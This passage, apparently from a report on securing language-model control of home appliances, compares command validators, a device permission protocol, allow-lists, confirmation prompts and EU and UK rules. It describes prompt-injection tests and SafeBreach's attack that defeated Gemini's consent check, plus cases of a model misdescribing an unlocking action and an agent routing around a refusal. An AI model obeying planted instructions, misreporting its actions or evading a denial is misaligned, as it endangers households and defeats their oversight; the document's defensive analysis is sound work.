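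One large model lost much less accuracy. It consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. When Zhang and colleagues removed 70 per cent of its experts, accuracy fell by just 0.37 points. But on one test set, the answers to 14.1 per cent of requests changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, at some stage of the pruning. A household that installed a smaller version of its assistant might find that the overall quality was the same but the sentence it used every evening had stopped working.

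### A validator tested on 390 spoken commands

Hewitt also built a checker she calls a gatekeeper and tested it in a complete voice assistant. A laptop played recordings of the 390 commands to a small voice device 40 centimetres away. One program transcribed each command, a Qwen2.5 model proposed changes to the home, and the gatekeeper checked them against a file of rules. Small lights represented the appliances.

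The rules file lists every device in the home, its settings and the values each setting accepts. In Hewitt's example, the front door lock can be "locked" or "unlocked", and the heating accepts 14 to 35 °C in steps of half a degree. The gatekeeper rejects any command that uses a device, setting or value not in the file.

It blocked something in 7.69 per cent of commands with the 7-billion-parameter model and 9.23 per cent with the 14-billion one. The larger model may have been blocked more often partly because it tried to do more. It proposed a change for 81 per cent of the commands, compared with 74 per cent for the smaller model. Hewitt sorted 35 of the larger model's blocked proposals by type:

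- 16 gave a setting a value that wasn't one of its options, such as "locked" for a window that could only be open or closed.
- 12 invented a setting, such as "pause" on a smart speaker.
- 5 used a number outside the range, including 95 for an air conditioner limited to 14 to 35 °C.
- 2 invented a device.

All of the blocked commands came from ordinary household requests, which supports the case for a checker. But most were impossible rather than dangerous, and an order to lock would have had no effect on a real window without a lock. Only the five commands with numbers outside the range look like ones that a device with weaker safeguards might have carried out with harmful results. Blocking the impossible commands is still useful, because otherwise the assistant would record the window as locked and might rely on that later.

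With the gatekeeper in place, the system handled about 81 per cent of commands correctly with the smaller model and 82 per cent with the larger one. Hewitt says the gatekeeper guarantees that no unsafe command will run, but this is true only if "unsafe" means outside the rules. In an earlier test without the gatekeeper, the 14-billion-parameter model responded to a request to guard the home by turning on a camera, locking the front door and setting the garage door's lock to "unlocked". Its output described these actions as having "enabled security measures". Each device setting in that output is an ordinary one, so a check of permitted values would let it through.

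The gatekeeper can reject one setting and approve another in the same proposal, which could be risky on a real appliance. In the air-conditioner example, the model proposed switching the machine on and setting it to 95. If the gatekeeper refuses only the temperature, the machine still comes on, at whatever setting it had before. That is a minor problem for an air conditioner. But if a model proposes heating an oven to 180 degrees with an invalid timer, blocking only the timer leaves the oven heating with no end time. For heaters and motors, refusing the whole proposal would be safer.

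Hewitt worries more about the opposite problem, a gatekeeper that frustrates people by rejecting commands that are almost right. If the model writes "living room lamp" and the file has "living room light", the gatekeeper rejects the command. She suggests letting it match similar names, move numbers to the nearest permitted value or ask the model to try again. Matching names seems reasonable when the home has only one such light. Adjusting numbers is a bad idea for heat, because the request for 95 degrees would become 35 and the room would get very hot. It is better to treat 95 as a sign that someone, or the transcription program, made a mistake.

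### A lamp under the Device Context Protocol

Hewitt wrote the rules for one simulated home by hand. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) instead proposes that each device come with a machine-readable file of its own limits, which any bridge can apply. The protocol is meant for chips too small to run MCP. On an ESP32, it added 27.6 kilobytes of program code and 0.6 kilobytes of working memory.

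Yang's example is a kitchen lamp. Its file lists two commands, one to set the brightness and one to read it. The first takes a level from 0 to 100 per cent and an optional fading time in milliseconds, which is zero unless the model supplies another value. Setting the brightness requires the "lamp.write" permission, and reading it requires "lamp.read".

The bridge gives each session with the model a capability token, a signed list of permissions with an expiry time. Suppose the owner says "set the kitchen lamp to half" and the model proposes a brightness of 50. The bridge checks that the token is genuine, is still valid and includes "lamp.write". It then checks that the command exists and that 50 is a number between 0 and 100. If all the checks pass, the bridge sends the lamp a message of about 19 bytes, roughly a tenth the size of the MCP equivalent. If the token contained only "lamp.read",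 the model could report the brightness but not change it.

The units in the file help prevent mistakes like the one with the Fahrenheit recipe in the oven example. The bridge shows the model that a temperature field expects Celsius, so the model is less likely to guess the unit. But the field still receives only a number. If the model enters 180, the bridge can't tell whether the recipe meant Celsius or Fahrenheit, so Yang goes too far in saying that the units eliminate a whole class of errors.

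A command can also support a dry run, in which the device predicts the result without changing anything. This could reveal that a request to "tidy up the lights" would turn off the lamp on the stairs. The bridge encourages dry runs before actions that are hard to reverse, such as unlocking a door. But a person or program still has to check whether the predicted result is acceptable, and a check by the model that proposed the command would not be independent.

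### What 675 tool calls showed

Yang tested the bridge's checks with five models from four Chinese companies. The test lamp had commands to set its brightness, change its label and reboot. Yang used 60 prompts, each repeated three times per model, to try to produce six kinds of bad calls. The models made 675 calls, and Yang ran each one through four sets of checks: those of the new protocol, plain MCP, an adaptation of MCP for small devices, and OpenAPI (a common format for describing web services).

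The clearest result was for attempts to exceed the session's permissions. The models asked 138 times to reboot the lamp, and the new protocol refused every call because the token did not include that permission. The two versions of MCP allowed all 138. This demonstrates Bhattarai and Vu's theorem well, but it isn't surprising, because a correct check of a command against a list of permissions should work every time. The developer of a bridge could also add such a check to MCP.

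In the prompt injection tests, the models made 160 calls in response to planted instructions, and the bridge refused 125 of them (78 per cent). In seven calls, the model obeyed and tried to reboot the lamp, and the bridge refused them all. In the other 153, the model copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label. Rules on the length and characters of a label stopped 118 of these, but 35 passed.

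A strange label on a lamp does no physical harm by itself, but if an assistant later reads out the names of the household's devices, the text enters the model's input again, now from the household's own equipment. The attack could then continue in another conversation with different permissions. This would depend on whether the assistant includes labels in its prompt, and Yang's study doesn't test it.

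Yang's paper also gives a block rate of 50 per cent for prompt injection, from an earlier set of 295 calls. In the first test on that set, the protocol had no rules for text fields and blocked only 30 per cent. Yang then limited the fields' length and permitted characters, ran the same calls again and got 50 per cent. The 78 per cent comes from the larger set. Neither the 50 nor the 78 per cent is the share of attacks that failed, because Yang left out every case in which the model made no call.

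The checks for bad numbers refused few calls. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, the models mostly sent 100, so the bridge refused only 11 per cent of calls in that category and 6 per cent in the category for confused units. This adjustment seems helpful for a lamp but would be unwise for a heater. The bridge receives only the changed number, so it cannot detect that the original request was odd.

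OpenAPI, with carefully written rules, did exactly as well as the new protocol, so the quality of the rules matters more than the format. The new protocol's advantage is that it fits on a small chip. Its checks add almost no delay. A message and its reply took 15.60 milliseconds, compared with 15.59 for a simpler format without the checks.

### Limits in the bridge, the hub or the device

The lamp does not check the token. In the current version of the protocol, it accepts every message as if a trusted bridge had approved it. This keeps the lamp cheap, but anyone who can send it messages directly bypasses the permissions and the bridge's range checks. Yang recommends adding a secret code to each message when other equipment shares the connection, but this is optional.

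Animus, the project whose water pump switches off after five seconds, enforces its limits on the chip. Its developer, APUS227, compiles a list of named pins into the firmware, and only the safety code can operate them. This comes close to complete mediation, at least for commands that go through the chip. The firmware also sets every output to its inactive state before connecting to the network, so a restart doesn't leave a pump running while the chip connects to Wi-Fi. The firmware records every action and refusal. To add a pin, the owner has to edit a table and install new firmware, so a model can't add one during a conversation.

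However, Animus does little to identify who sends a command. An access token is optional, and without one a program on the home network may be able to use every permitted pin.

Home Assistant lets owners choose which devices a voice assistant can see and control. This allow-list is simple and effective, since a model can't unlock a door through Home Assistant without access to the lock. But owners grant access to whole devices rather than individual commands, so an owner who wants to ask whether the door is locked may also have to let the assistant control the lock.

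Matter, a widely used smart-home standard, puts more of the security in the devices, which Yang describes as the reverse of the new protocol's approach. Each Matter device keeps a list of the controllers that may use it and gives each controller a level of access, such as permission to view the device's state, operate it or change its configuration. This would stop a stranger's phone from operating the lamp, but the owner's hub has permission, so it could still send a command that began in somebody's email.

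| Where the limit is | What it handles well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant's choice of devices | Keeping a lock or heater away from the assistant | A bad command to a device the owner did choose |
| Bridge, as in the Device Context Protocol | Permissions for each session, ranges and units | Messages that reach the device without passing through the bridge |
| Device firmware, as in Animus | Pins and running time, even if the bridge fails | Who asked, and why |
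| Access list on a Matter device | Controllers that don't belong to the household | A trusted controller that follows a hidden instruction |

These limits work best together because each lets through some unsafe commands that another would block. A heater might accept commands only from the owner's hub and run for at most an hour at a time. The hub's bridge might also restrict the temperature and give most conversations a token that doesn't permit heating commands. However, the household then has more rules to keep up to date, and someone whose command is refused may struggle to find out which rule blocked it.

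### A permitted command at the wrong moment

On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co car in China hit a highway guardrail. Its voice system had misinterpreted a command to turn off the interior reading lights and turned off the headlights, according to Caixin Global's *Smart car that mistakenly turned off headlights sparks safety debate* (2026). CarNewsChina's *Car crashes after voice command kills headlights* (2026) reported that the crash happened at night. The driver tried and failed to turn the headlights back on before the crash, according to Global Times.

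"Turn off the headlights" is a reasonable command in a parked car, but a list that ignores the car's speed would also permit it on a dark highway. A range check wouldn't help, because the command contains no number. Lynk & Co apologised and sent out an update that let drivers turn off the headlights only by hand while the car was moving. In Bhattarai and Vu's terms, the output of σ now depends on the context. The voice system may still mishear "reading lights", but that mistake can no longer turn off the headlights while the car is moving.

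The case also shows why a rule should cover effects rather than names. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, reported that cars mostly rejected direct requests to turn off the headlights, but that on some models a request about "all lights" worked. A home can have the same gap if the assistant may not switch off the freezer's smart plug but may switch off "everything in the kitchen". To close it, the bridge has to expand the group and check each device in it.

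The carmaker had an advantage over most appliance makers, because a car can always detect whether it is moving, while an oven usually can't detect a tea towel. A household can write rules using the information its devices have, such as the time, the temperature or whether anyone is at home, but this information doesn't always show which action is safe. A rule against heating an empty house would prevent some fires but also stop the owner from warming the house before coming home.

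The driver's failed attempts to restore the lights also suggest that commands that reduce danger should be easier to give than commands that increase it. The safe command is "on" for headlights on a dark road and "off" for an oven. A manufacturer could build an oven that accepts "off" from anywhere but has no remote command for "on". Animus treats the inactive state as safe for every output, which suits a water pump but not the heating in a cold house.

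### Harmful sequences and free text

A series of permitted commands can do what no single one is allowed to do. Animus turns off the pump after five seconds, but its description doesn't mention a minimum rest before the pump can restart. If the model sent a new "on" command one second after each switch-off, the pump would run for five seconds out of every six, or about 20 hours a day. Yang's tokens have a similar gap, since they don't limit how often a model can use a permission. A limit on total use, such as two minutes of pumping a day, would prevent this, but the running total has to be stored where a restart won't erase it.

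Combinations of devices are harder to cover. Switching off a camera and unlocking a door may each be fine, but together they could help a burglar. Hewitt suggests adding rules for combinations, such as preventing anyone from disabling the security system at night. But nobody will review every combination, because a home with 30 commands has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, even ignoring order.

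A short list of permitted commands is easier to check for conflicts. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway in which models propose groups of defensive measures against network attacks, such as blocking a sender or isolating part of the network. Fixed code then checks which measures conflict and whether the gateway has the resources to run them together. The ten measures form only 45 pairs, few enough for people to review. The system activated no conflicting measures in its tests, as expected when the code refuses every conflict on its list. The researchers did not test appliances, where a conflict may depend on the room as well as the commands.

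Free text is the other weak point. Hewitt's gatekeeper accepts any words as the name of a song or programme, because nobody can list every song in advance, and leaves the check to the music service. Yang's label field had the same problem, and some attacks still passed after the protocol gained limits on text. Limiting length and characters works well for a lamp's name, which needs only a few ordinary letters, but is less useful for a message to a neighbour, which could contain almost anything.

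A free-text field is most powerful when it accepts a program. ESP-Claw's command for saving a file could be a single line on an allow-list, but approving it means approving every script the model might save, as with a signed interpreter. A gate would therefore have to apply the heater's limits both when the model saves a script or rule and every time that script or rule triggers an action.

### What a list costs in flexibility

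A fixed list of commands restricts what the machine can do, but people can still make requests in their own words. They don't have to memorise phrases as they did with the older assistants, so the list preserves people's reason for choosing language models. "It's too bright in here" can still dim the lamp, because the model turns the sentence into a permitted command. Hewitt gave her best model 40 requests about moods and preferences, and it proposed fully relevant changes for 67.5 per cent of them using only the devices and settings in the simulated home.

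A list of permitted commands therefore has few drawbacks for an ordinary appliance. An oven has only a handful of functions, and the owner loses nothing when the gate refuses one the oven doesn't have. Rules that are too tight do cause problems, such as a 230 °C limit that rules out a pizza that needs 250 °C. Bhattarai and Vu suggest starting with conservative rules and expanding them after testing, with a target of refusing less than 5 per cent of legitimate requests. In a household that gives 20 commands a day, a 5 per cent rate would mean one wrongful refusal a day, and many owners would look for a way to turn the gate off.

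A list is much more limiting on a general-purpose board, such as one running ESP-Claw, because the owner bought it to do things that its maker didn't plan. Bhattarai and Vu answer that a deployer can add any legitimate action to the list, and that the design is meant to exclude unlimited, free-form execution. They also admit that writing good rules is very difficult and that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary action is safe. A hobbyist can avoid that problem by restricting only the heater function, as described earlier, and letting scripts use the lights and sensors without restriction.

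## Asking a person to confirm

An allow-list either always permits "unlock the front door" or always refuses it. Permitting the command means a hidden instruction can trigger it, while refusing it means the owner has to get up to let in a friend. Many products therefore use confirmation, in which software holds a command until a person approves it. The four common forms of approval provide different evidence about who answered, where they were and what they understood.

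| Form | Identity | Presence | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "yes" | Almost nothing, because any voice may do | A sound reached the microphone | Somebody said yes, perhaps to a different question |
| PIN | The person knows the code | Little, because some products also accept it on a screen | The person probably realised that the action was a protected one |
| Prompt on a second device | The person can use the owner's phone | The person has the phone, which may be anywhere | Depends on what the screen shows |
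| Button on the appliance | The person could get into the room | Somebody is beside the appliance | The person could see the appliance and, if it has a display, the pending action |

A spoken "yes" is the quickest form of confirmation and the weakest. Unless the product also checks a voice profile, the word can come from a visitor or a television. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so three random guesses have a 0.03 per cent chance of success. The chance is much higher for someone who knows the owner's birthday or has overheard the code.

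A phone's fingerprint check gives better evidence of who approved a command than a button on the oven does, but an owner who approves it from work can't look inside the oven. The button requires someone to be there, though that person could be a young child. Unlike the remote-start button described earlier, this button should approve only one command, just before the oven starts.

### Second checks in Google Home and Alexa

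In Google Home, a second check adds another round of messages. When the owner asks to unlock the door, Google's assistant sends the command to the manufacturer's cloud service, which replies that it needs a challenge first. The assistant asks the owner for a code and resends the command with it. According to Google's *Secondary User Verification*, the manufacturer then checks the code. With a yes-or-no challenge, the second message carries only the value "true", so the manufacturer has to trust that the assistant understood the answer correctly.

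The manufacturer decides which commands need a challenge and when. For example, a door might require one only when the owner's electronic key fob isn't nearby. Google limits this choice for some products. To be certified, they must ask for a PIN before unlocking a lock, disarming an alarm, switching a camera on or off, or opening or closing a door, gate, garage or window. The same rule covers restarting or updating a router.

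Ovens and heaters aren't on the list, which seems to be mainly about intruders. The only required question about temperature is for air conditioners in Japan, where a yes or no is enough. The requirements also depend on the device type the manufacturer declares, so a garage door that a hobbyist operates through a smart plug may count as a plug.

In Google's sample dialogues, the assistant does not always state the setting it is about to apply. In one, the user asks to dim the living room light, and the assistant says it is doing so and asks whether the user is sure, without mentioning that the pending command sets the brightness to 12 per cent. In another, the user asks to put the air conditioner in heating mode, and the assistant asks about setting the heat to 28 degrees. The manufacturer's system supplied that number, so the question reveals a detail that the user did not specify and might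 want to change. Such questions can include thermostat temperatures but not cooking temperatures.

Alexa leaves more of the decision to the owner. Voice unlocking is off until the owner enables it in the Alexa app. According to the lock maker Schlage (2023), Alexa then asks for a PIN and disables voice unlocking after three wrong attempts. Owners must also opt in to disarming an alarm by voice, and either Amazon checks the code or the alarm company checks the customer's existing PIN. *Enable secure commands*, from the security company Alarm.com, describes a choice between two Alexa services, only one of which supports PIN-protected commands such as opening the garage.

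For other devices, Amazon's *Alexa Discovery Objects Reference* says manufacturers can request a confirmation, but only for commands that switch the power or control a thermostat. The cooking interfaces aren't included. An oven maker that also uses the power interface could have Alexa ask before switching the oven on, but not before raising it from 180 to 250 degrees. Some makers instead require a step at the appliance. Thermador's *Amazon Alexa* tells owners to activate remote start on the oven before using the assistant.

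Amazon also offers a one-time consent to a safety warning, which customers must accept before they can control the devices through Alexa. Amazon's *Alexa.ConsentManagement.ConsentRequiredReporter Interface 1.0* gives the example of the fire hazard of switching on an electric heater remotely. Acceptance shows that somebody received general information about heaters, but it doesn't show that anyone checked for a blanket over the heater before switching it on months later.

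### How ThinQ Claw asks for permission

ThinQ Claw, LG's messaging agent, puts its questions in the chat. In an example Lim describes, the agent finds a four-day trip in the family's calendar and offers to put the appliances into energy-saving mode and pause the automations. Once the user approves, it turns off the lights and television and starts a mode for empty homes. One "yes" covers all of this, and the question doesn't list the automations, so an owner might agree without remembering that one of them keeps the pipes from freezing.

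Users can also tell the agent to stop asking for confirmation. An LG executive told reporters that users can say "Execute it without asking next time", according to Im. ThinQ Claw then remembers the preference and acts by itself in similar situations. This is convenient for an air purifier, but the word "similar" is wide open to interpretation. A standing permission would be safer with fixed limits that ordinary code could enforce, such as 24 to 28 degrees for the air conditioner on weekday evenings.

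Song (2026), in *LGELECTRONICS to Launch “Agent AI ‘ThinQ Clo’” by Year-End*, reports that the service will use personal information only after consent. Consent to data use is separate from approval of an action, so a user who lets an agent read the calendar hasn't approved what it later does with the heating.

### The failure of Gemini's consent check

After the calendar-invitation study, Google added a check of whether the user had agreed to certain actions. SafeBreach's notification attack, described earlier, defeated this check because what the user heard differed from what the system evaluated. Gemini could therefore treat the user as having agreed to an action they knew nothing about, including control of home devices. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* describes the weakness as a gap between the user's perception and the security check.

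SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google mitigated it in mid-November by improving its content classifiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. SafeBreach published the research on 3 June 2026. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reported that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in real attacks. Better classifiers block more hostile text before it reaches the consent check, but they don't ensure that the user hears what the check evaluates.

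Software outside the model should show the person a confirmation question generated from the exact action waiting to run, so that the question matches the command. If the model writes the question, an attacker who has misled the model may control both the action and its description.

### "Unlock the front door now?"

Suppose an owner in bed asks the assistant to read out new messages, and one of them misleads the model into proposing to unlock the front door. The lock has a small display and a button on the inside of the door. Its firmware stores one fixed sentence for each command and displays the one that matches the command it received, in this case "Unlock the front door now?" The model can't change the wording because the display accepts no text from it. Nobody presses the button, so the lock discards the command after 30 seconds.

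In a second design, the assistant writes the question itself and asks aloud, "Shall I finish sorting out the front door for the night?" The owner assumes this means locking it and says yes, and the door unlocks. This could happen without an attacker if the model had misinterpreted an earlier request. Even if the assistant used the same words as the lock's display, they would be weaker evidence of what the lock will do, because a model can ask about locking the door and then send the command to unlock it.

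The approval must also apply only to the command on the display. If the model changes its request to "unlock and stay unlocked" after the owner has pressed the button, the lock should require a new approval. The display could be in the manufacturer's phone app, so that an owner could approve commands from work. But an agent that can operate the phone might press the button itself, so the app would have to require a fingerprint or something else the agent can't supply.

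Exact wording doesn't help if the owner can't understand it. "Set pin 7 high" describes the command perfectly, but few people would know that it starts the bedroom heater. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly argues that a computer agent's raw commands let technical users judge a request but usually don't help others, and that a bare "Allow this action?" gives nobody enough information to decide. Somebody therefore has to give pin 7 a meaningful name before the fixed code can display a question the owner will understand.

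### How much a better question helps

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the information in a question affects the answer. Eighty volunteers, divided equally among four designs, each judged 12 requests from an AI agent handling email, documents or purchases. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
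|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Seeing the exact action helped people, but they also needed to know what had led to it. A request to send a file to an approved person looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the file contains forbidden data. At home, "Unlock the front door now?" would be more alarming if the display added that the assistant had just switched off the camera. Hossain and colleagues took such facts from a separate monitor that recorded the agent's actions, because the agent's own account might be wrong.

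The advantage of the last design over the log is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The trial also didn't test questions that a misled agent had worded deceptively, so the case for fixed wording rests on the reasoning above and the Gemini failure. Even with the best design, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the test were unsafe, whereas most at home would be harmless, so people might become less careful.

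### Approving by habit

People who see many approval prompts may stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's report on its coding agent, gives the most direct measurement. Of 1,053 paid testers who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

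Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check that would replace most of these prompts, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also judged computer commands in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. A question about one's own front door is more personal and easier to understand. But the early rate is still worrying, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many prompts, which fatigue can't fully explain.

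Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed AI-written code for public software projects over about seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and the AI-written code may have improved enough to justify more approvals. They consider habit the better explanation because reviewers also commented less.

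People may also turn off the questions if they come too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative questions to 31. One such question named a script without showing what it would do, much like asking a homeowner to approve "run evening script".

These studies make it hard to justify asking for confirmation before every action, but none took place in a home, so they don't show how often people would approve a bad request to a lock or heater. A household that gives 20 commands a day would face 140 questions a week, or perhaps two if the system asked only before unlocking the door remotely.

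Asking a person to approve a whole plan at once also reduces the number of requests. For a bedtime routine, the system could show one list of actions, such as locking the doors, lowering the heating to 17 degrees and turning off the lights. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, but people also reject safe plans because they would prefer different ones.

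Software could instead screen commands and let most of them through without asking anyone to confirm. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, far more than the testers themselves blocked. That is a good reason to use a similar filter before asking a household to confirm a command. Anthropic's check still missed about one in nine, so a lock shouldn't open just because a model classifies the request as safe.

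The system also has to respect a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, asks what "deny" means if an agent can find another way to reach the same result. If an owner refuses to unlock the front door, the assistant shouldn't open the garage instead. The software that enforces the refusal has to block other routes into the house, at least until the owner makes a new request.

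### People who can't reach a button, and actions that can't wait

Voice control is especially useful to people who have difficulty reaching switches, and a mandatory button on the appliance could remove that benefit. A bedside button the owner has paired with the lock would still show that somebody was in the house. For a blind person, the lock could play a recording of its fixed sentence as well as displaying it. For someone who can't speak a PIN, Google's system can show a PIN prompt on a screen.

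These substitutes don't all prove the same thing. A phone prompt works well for a lock, where the main question is who wants it open, but it is a poor substitute for the button on an oven, where somebody needs to look inside. A camera might help, or a carer could check the oven and press the button. If neither is available, the household has to weigh the risk of fire against the owner's independence, and a manufacturer shouldn't make that choice for them by offering only one form of confirmation.

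Urgent commands that reduce danger, such as turning off an oven or closing a water valve during a leak, shouldn't wait for a person to confirm them. Unlocking the door for paramedics is harder, since the same command could let in a burglar. The owner could approve unlocking without confirmation in advance, for example by allowing a monitored emergency button to open the door, but instructions hidden in a message shouldn't be able to trigger that button.

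The designer must also choose what happens when nobody answers. An oven that hasn't started should stay off. An oven that has been on for three hours could prompt the user to confirm that it should continue, and switch off if there is no reply. If nobody answers a request to turn off the heating in January, the heating should stay on.

### Which commands deserve a question

Asking a person to confirm a command is worthwhile when a mistake could do serious or lasting harm, the command is fairly rare, and the person can decide from what they see. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests showing whether an action can be undone and reserving stronger warnings or extra confirmation for those that can't. The table applies these criteria to a typical home.

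| Command | Suggested confirmation |
|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp, play music | None |
| Turn off an oven, close a water valve | None |
| Set the heating between 18 and 22 °C | None |
| Turn off the heating for several days in winter | Phone prompt that names the dates |
| Start an oven or portable heater | Button on the appliance, shortly before it starts |
| Unlock a door, open a garage, disarm an alarm | PIN or phone prompt with fixed wording |
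| Save a rule that controls a heater or lock | Phone prompt that shows the whole rule, including when it ends |
| Install firmware from a new source, add a signing key | Button on the device |

The need for confirmation can depend on where a request came from. An owner who asks for 21 degrees doesn't need to confirm it, but the command gate described earlier could require confirmation if the model has just read an invitation. The system has to ask about a stored rule when the model saves it, since the owner may be asleep or away when it runs. A prompt such as "Bedroom heater on below 25 °C, every day, no end date" would give the owner a chance to notice the missing end date before the rule began.

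## What laws and standards require of manufacturers

Shoppers can't tell from the box whether an oven limits commands or shows a rule before saving it, so manufacturers have little commercial reason to pay for these safeguards unless a law requires them. Legislators wrote the existing rules mostly with intruders and faulty parts in mind, so the rules are a poor fit for an oven that correctly carries out a command nobody intended.

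### Europe's cybersecurity rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, but the main design requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027.

From then on, a product must have a level of cybersecurity that suits its risks, secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces these requirements from the Act's first annex. The annex also requires protection against unauthorised access, and against changes to commands, programs or settings that the user hasn't authorised. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product, and that lasts at least five years unless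 the product's expected life is shorter.

These duties address several failures described earlier, including the default passwords on supermarket refrigeration controllers and the DJI servers that let one customer control thousands of vacuum cleaners. But products sold before 11 December 2027 must meet the design requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. An oven sold in December 2026 could still be in use in 2040 without ever having had to meet them.

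The reporting duty does cover older products. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the website, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, that receives these reports. The attacks on French supermarkets came a month after the duty began. A controller's manufacturer would have had to report any exploited flaw it learned of, even in an old model, though the report alone would not have fixed the flaw.

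The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. The engineer who found himself in control of 7,000 vacuums had no malicious intent, so his discovery alone would not meet this definition. A model mistaking Celsius for Fahrenheit would not meet it either. The General Product Safety Regulation, another EU law, fills part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to report accidents in which a product has killed or seriously harmed someone, whether or not an attacker was involved.

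Whether the Act covers the language model depends on who is responsible for it. The Act covers cloud software that the manufacturer designs, or has others design on its behalf, if the product needs that software for one of its functions. An oven maker's own cloud assistant would probably be covered. If the oven maker instead rents a general-purpose model from another company, the model may be an outside dependency. Guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026 explains how to distinguish the two and when the manufacturer has to investigate an outside supplier, according to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The guidance isn't binding, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes, but regulators are expected to consult it.

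Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, home assistants that take natural-language requests belong to a class of "important" products, according to JD Supra's *New EU Regulation Clarifies Cybersecurity Rules for IoT Devices*. Their manufacturers can assess their own products only if they fully follow a recognised standard, and otherwise need an outside assessor. However, the Act classes a product by its core function, and building in an assistant doesn't by itself change that class. Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU law, reproduces the Commission's comparison with a smartphone, which isn't classed as a password manager just because it contains one. A smart speaker that passes commands to an oven therefore faces a stricter assessment than an oven with the same assistant built in, even though the heat comes from the oven in both cases.

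Until the main duties begin, most Wi-Fi and Bluetooth products have to meet cybersecurity requirements under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, which have applied since 1 August 2025. Manufacturers usually show compliance by following EN 18031, a standard whose three parts cover network harm, personal data and fraud. The Commission accepted it with restrictions. For example, a manufacturer can't rely on the standard alone if owners can use the device without setting a password. None of the parts covers overheating, which falls under the directive's general safety requirement.

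### A draft standard for home assistants

ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to set security requirements for language control of household devices. The European standards body published the draft in July 2026. It covers products that process "natural language prompts" and use them to control devices or reach other services in the home. According to CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards*, the approval process for this and 16 other drafts was expected to run from September to November. Compliance will be voluntary, but once the EU formally recognises the standard, authorities will presume that a product meeting it complies with the parts of the Cyber Resilience Act that the standard covers.

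The draft defines a category of functions "whose use can cause harm", which includes any that can affect people's safety or privacy, so starting an oven should qualify. It sets requirements for access control and authentication for these functions, including how the manufacturer configures authentication by default. Other requirements cover secure boot, logs of security events and least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the permissions it needs.

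The draft includes a worked example of how well a four-digit PIN withstands guessing. An attacker needs three seconds for each guess and has to wait an hour after every three failures. Each round of three guesses therefore takes 3,609 seconds, which allows about 72 guesses a day. With 10,000 possible PINs, the chance of success is about 0.72 per cent a day. An attacker who never repeated a guess would have about a 22 per cent chance of success after 30 days. A lock that only slows down guessing should therefore also warn the owner about repeated failures.

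None of the draft's requirement headings mentions prompt injection. Two cover the validation and sanitisation of outside input, which might include recipes and invitations. A conventional validator checks for malformed data, such as letters in a number field, but a recipe with a planted instruction is well-formed text. Authentication would not stop it either, as with the calendar invitations. Another ETSI document, TS 104 223 (2025), lists indirect prompt injection as a risk, but it covers the security of AI systems in general rather than household devices.

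### Britain and the United States

ETSI's EN 303 645 is an older and broader standard for consumer devices. Its scope includes passwords, vulnerability reports, updates, software integrity and input validation. Britain made three of its ideas compulsory through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose product rules took effect on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers may not use a universal default password, must tell people how to report security problems, and must publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. They choose that period themselves. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

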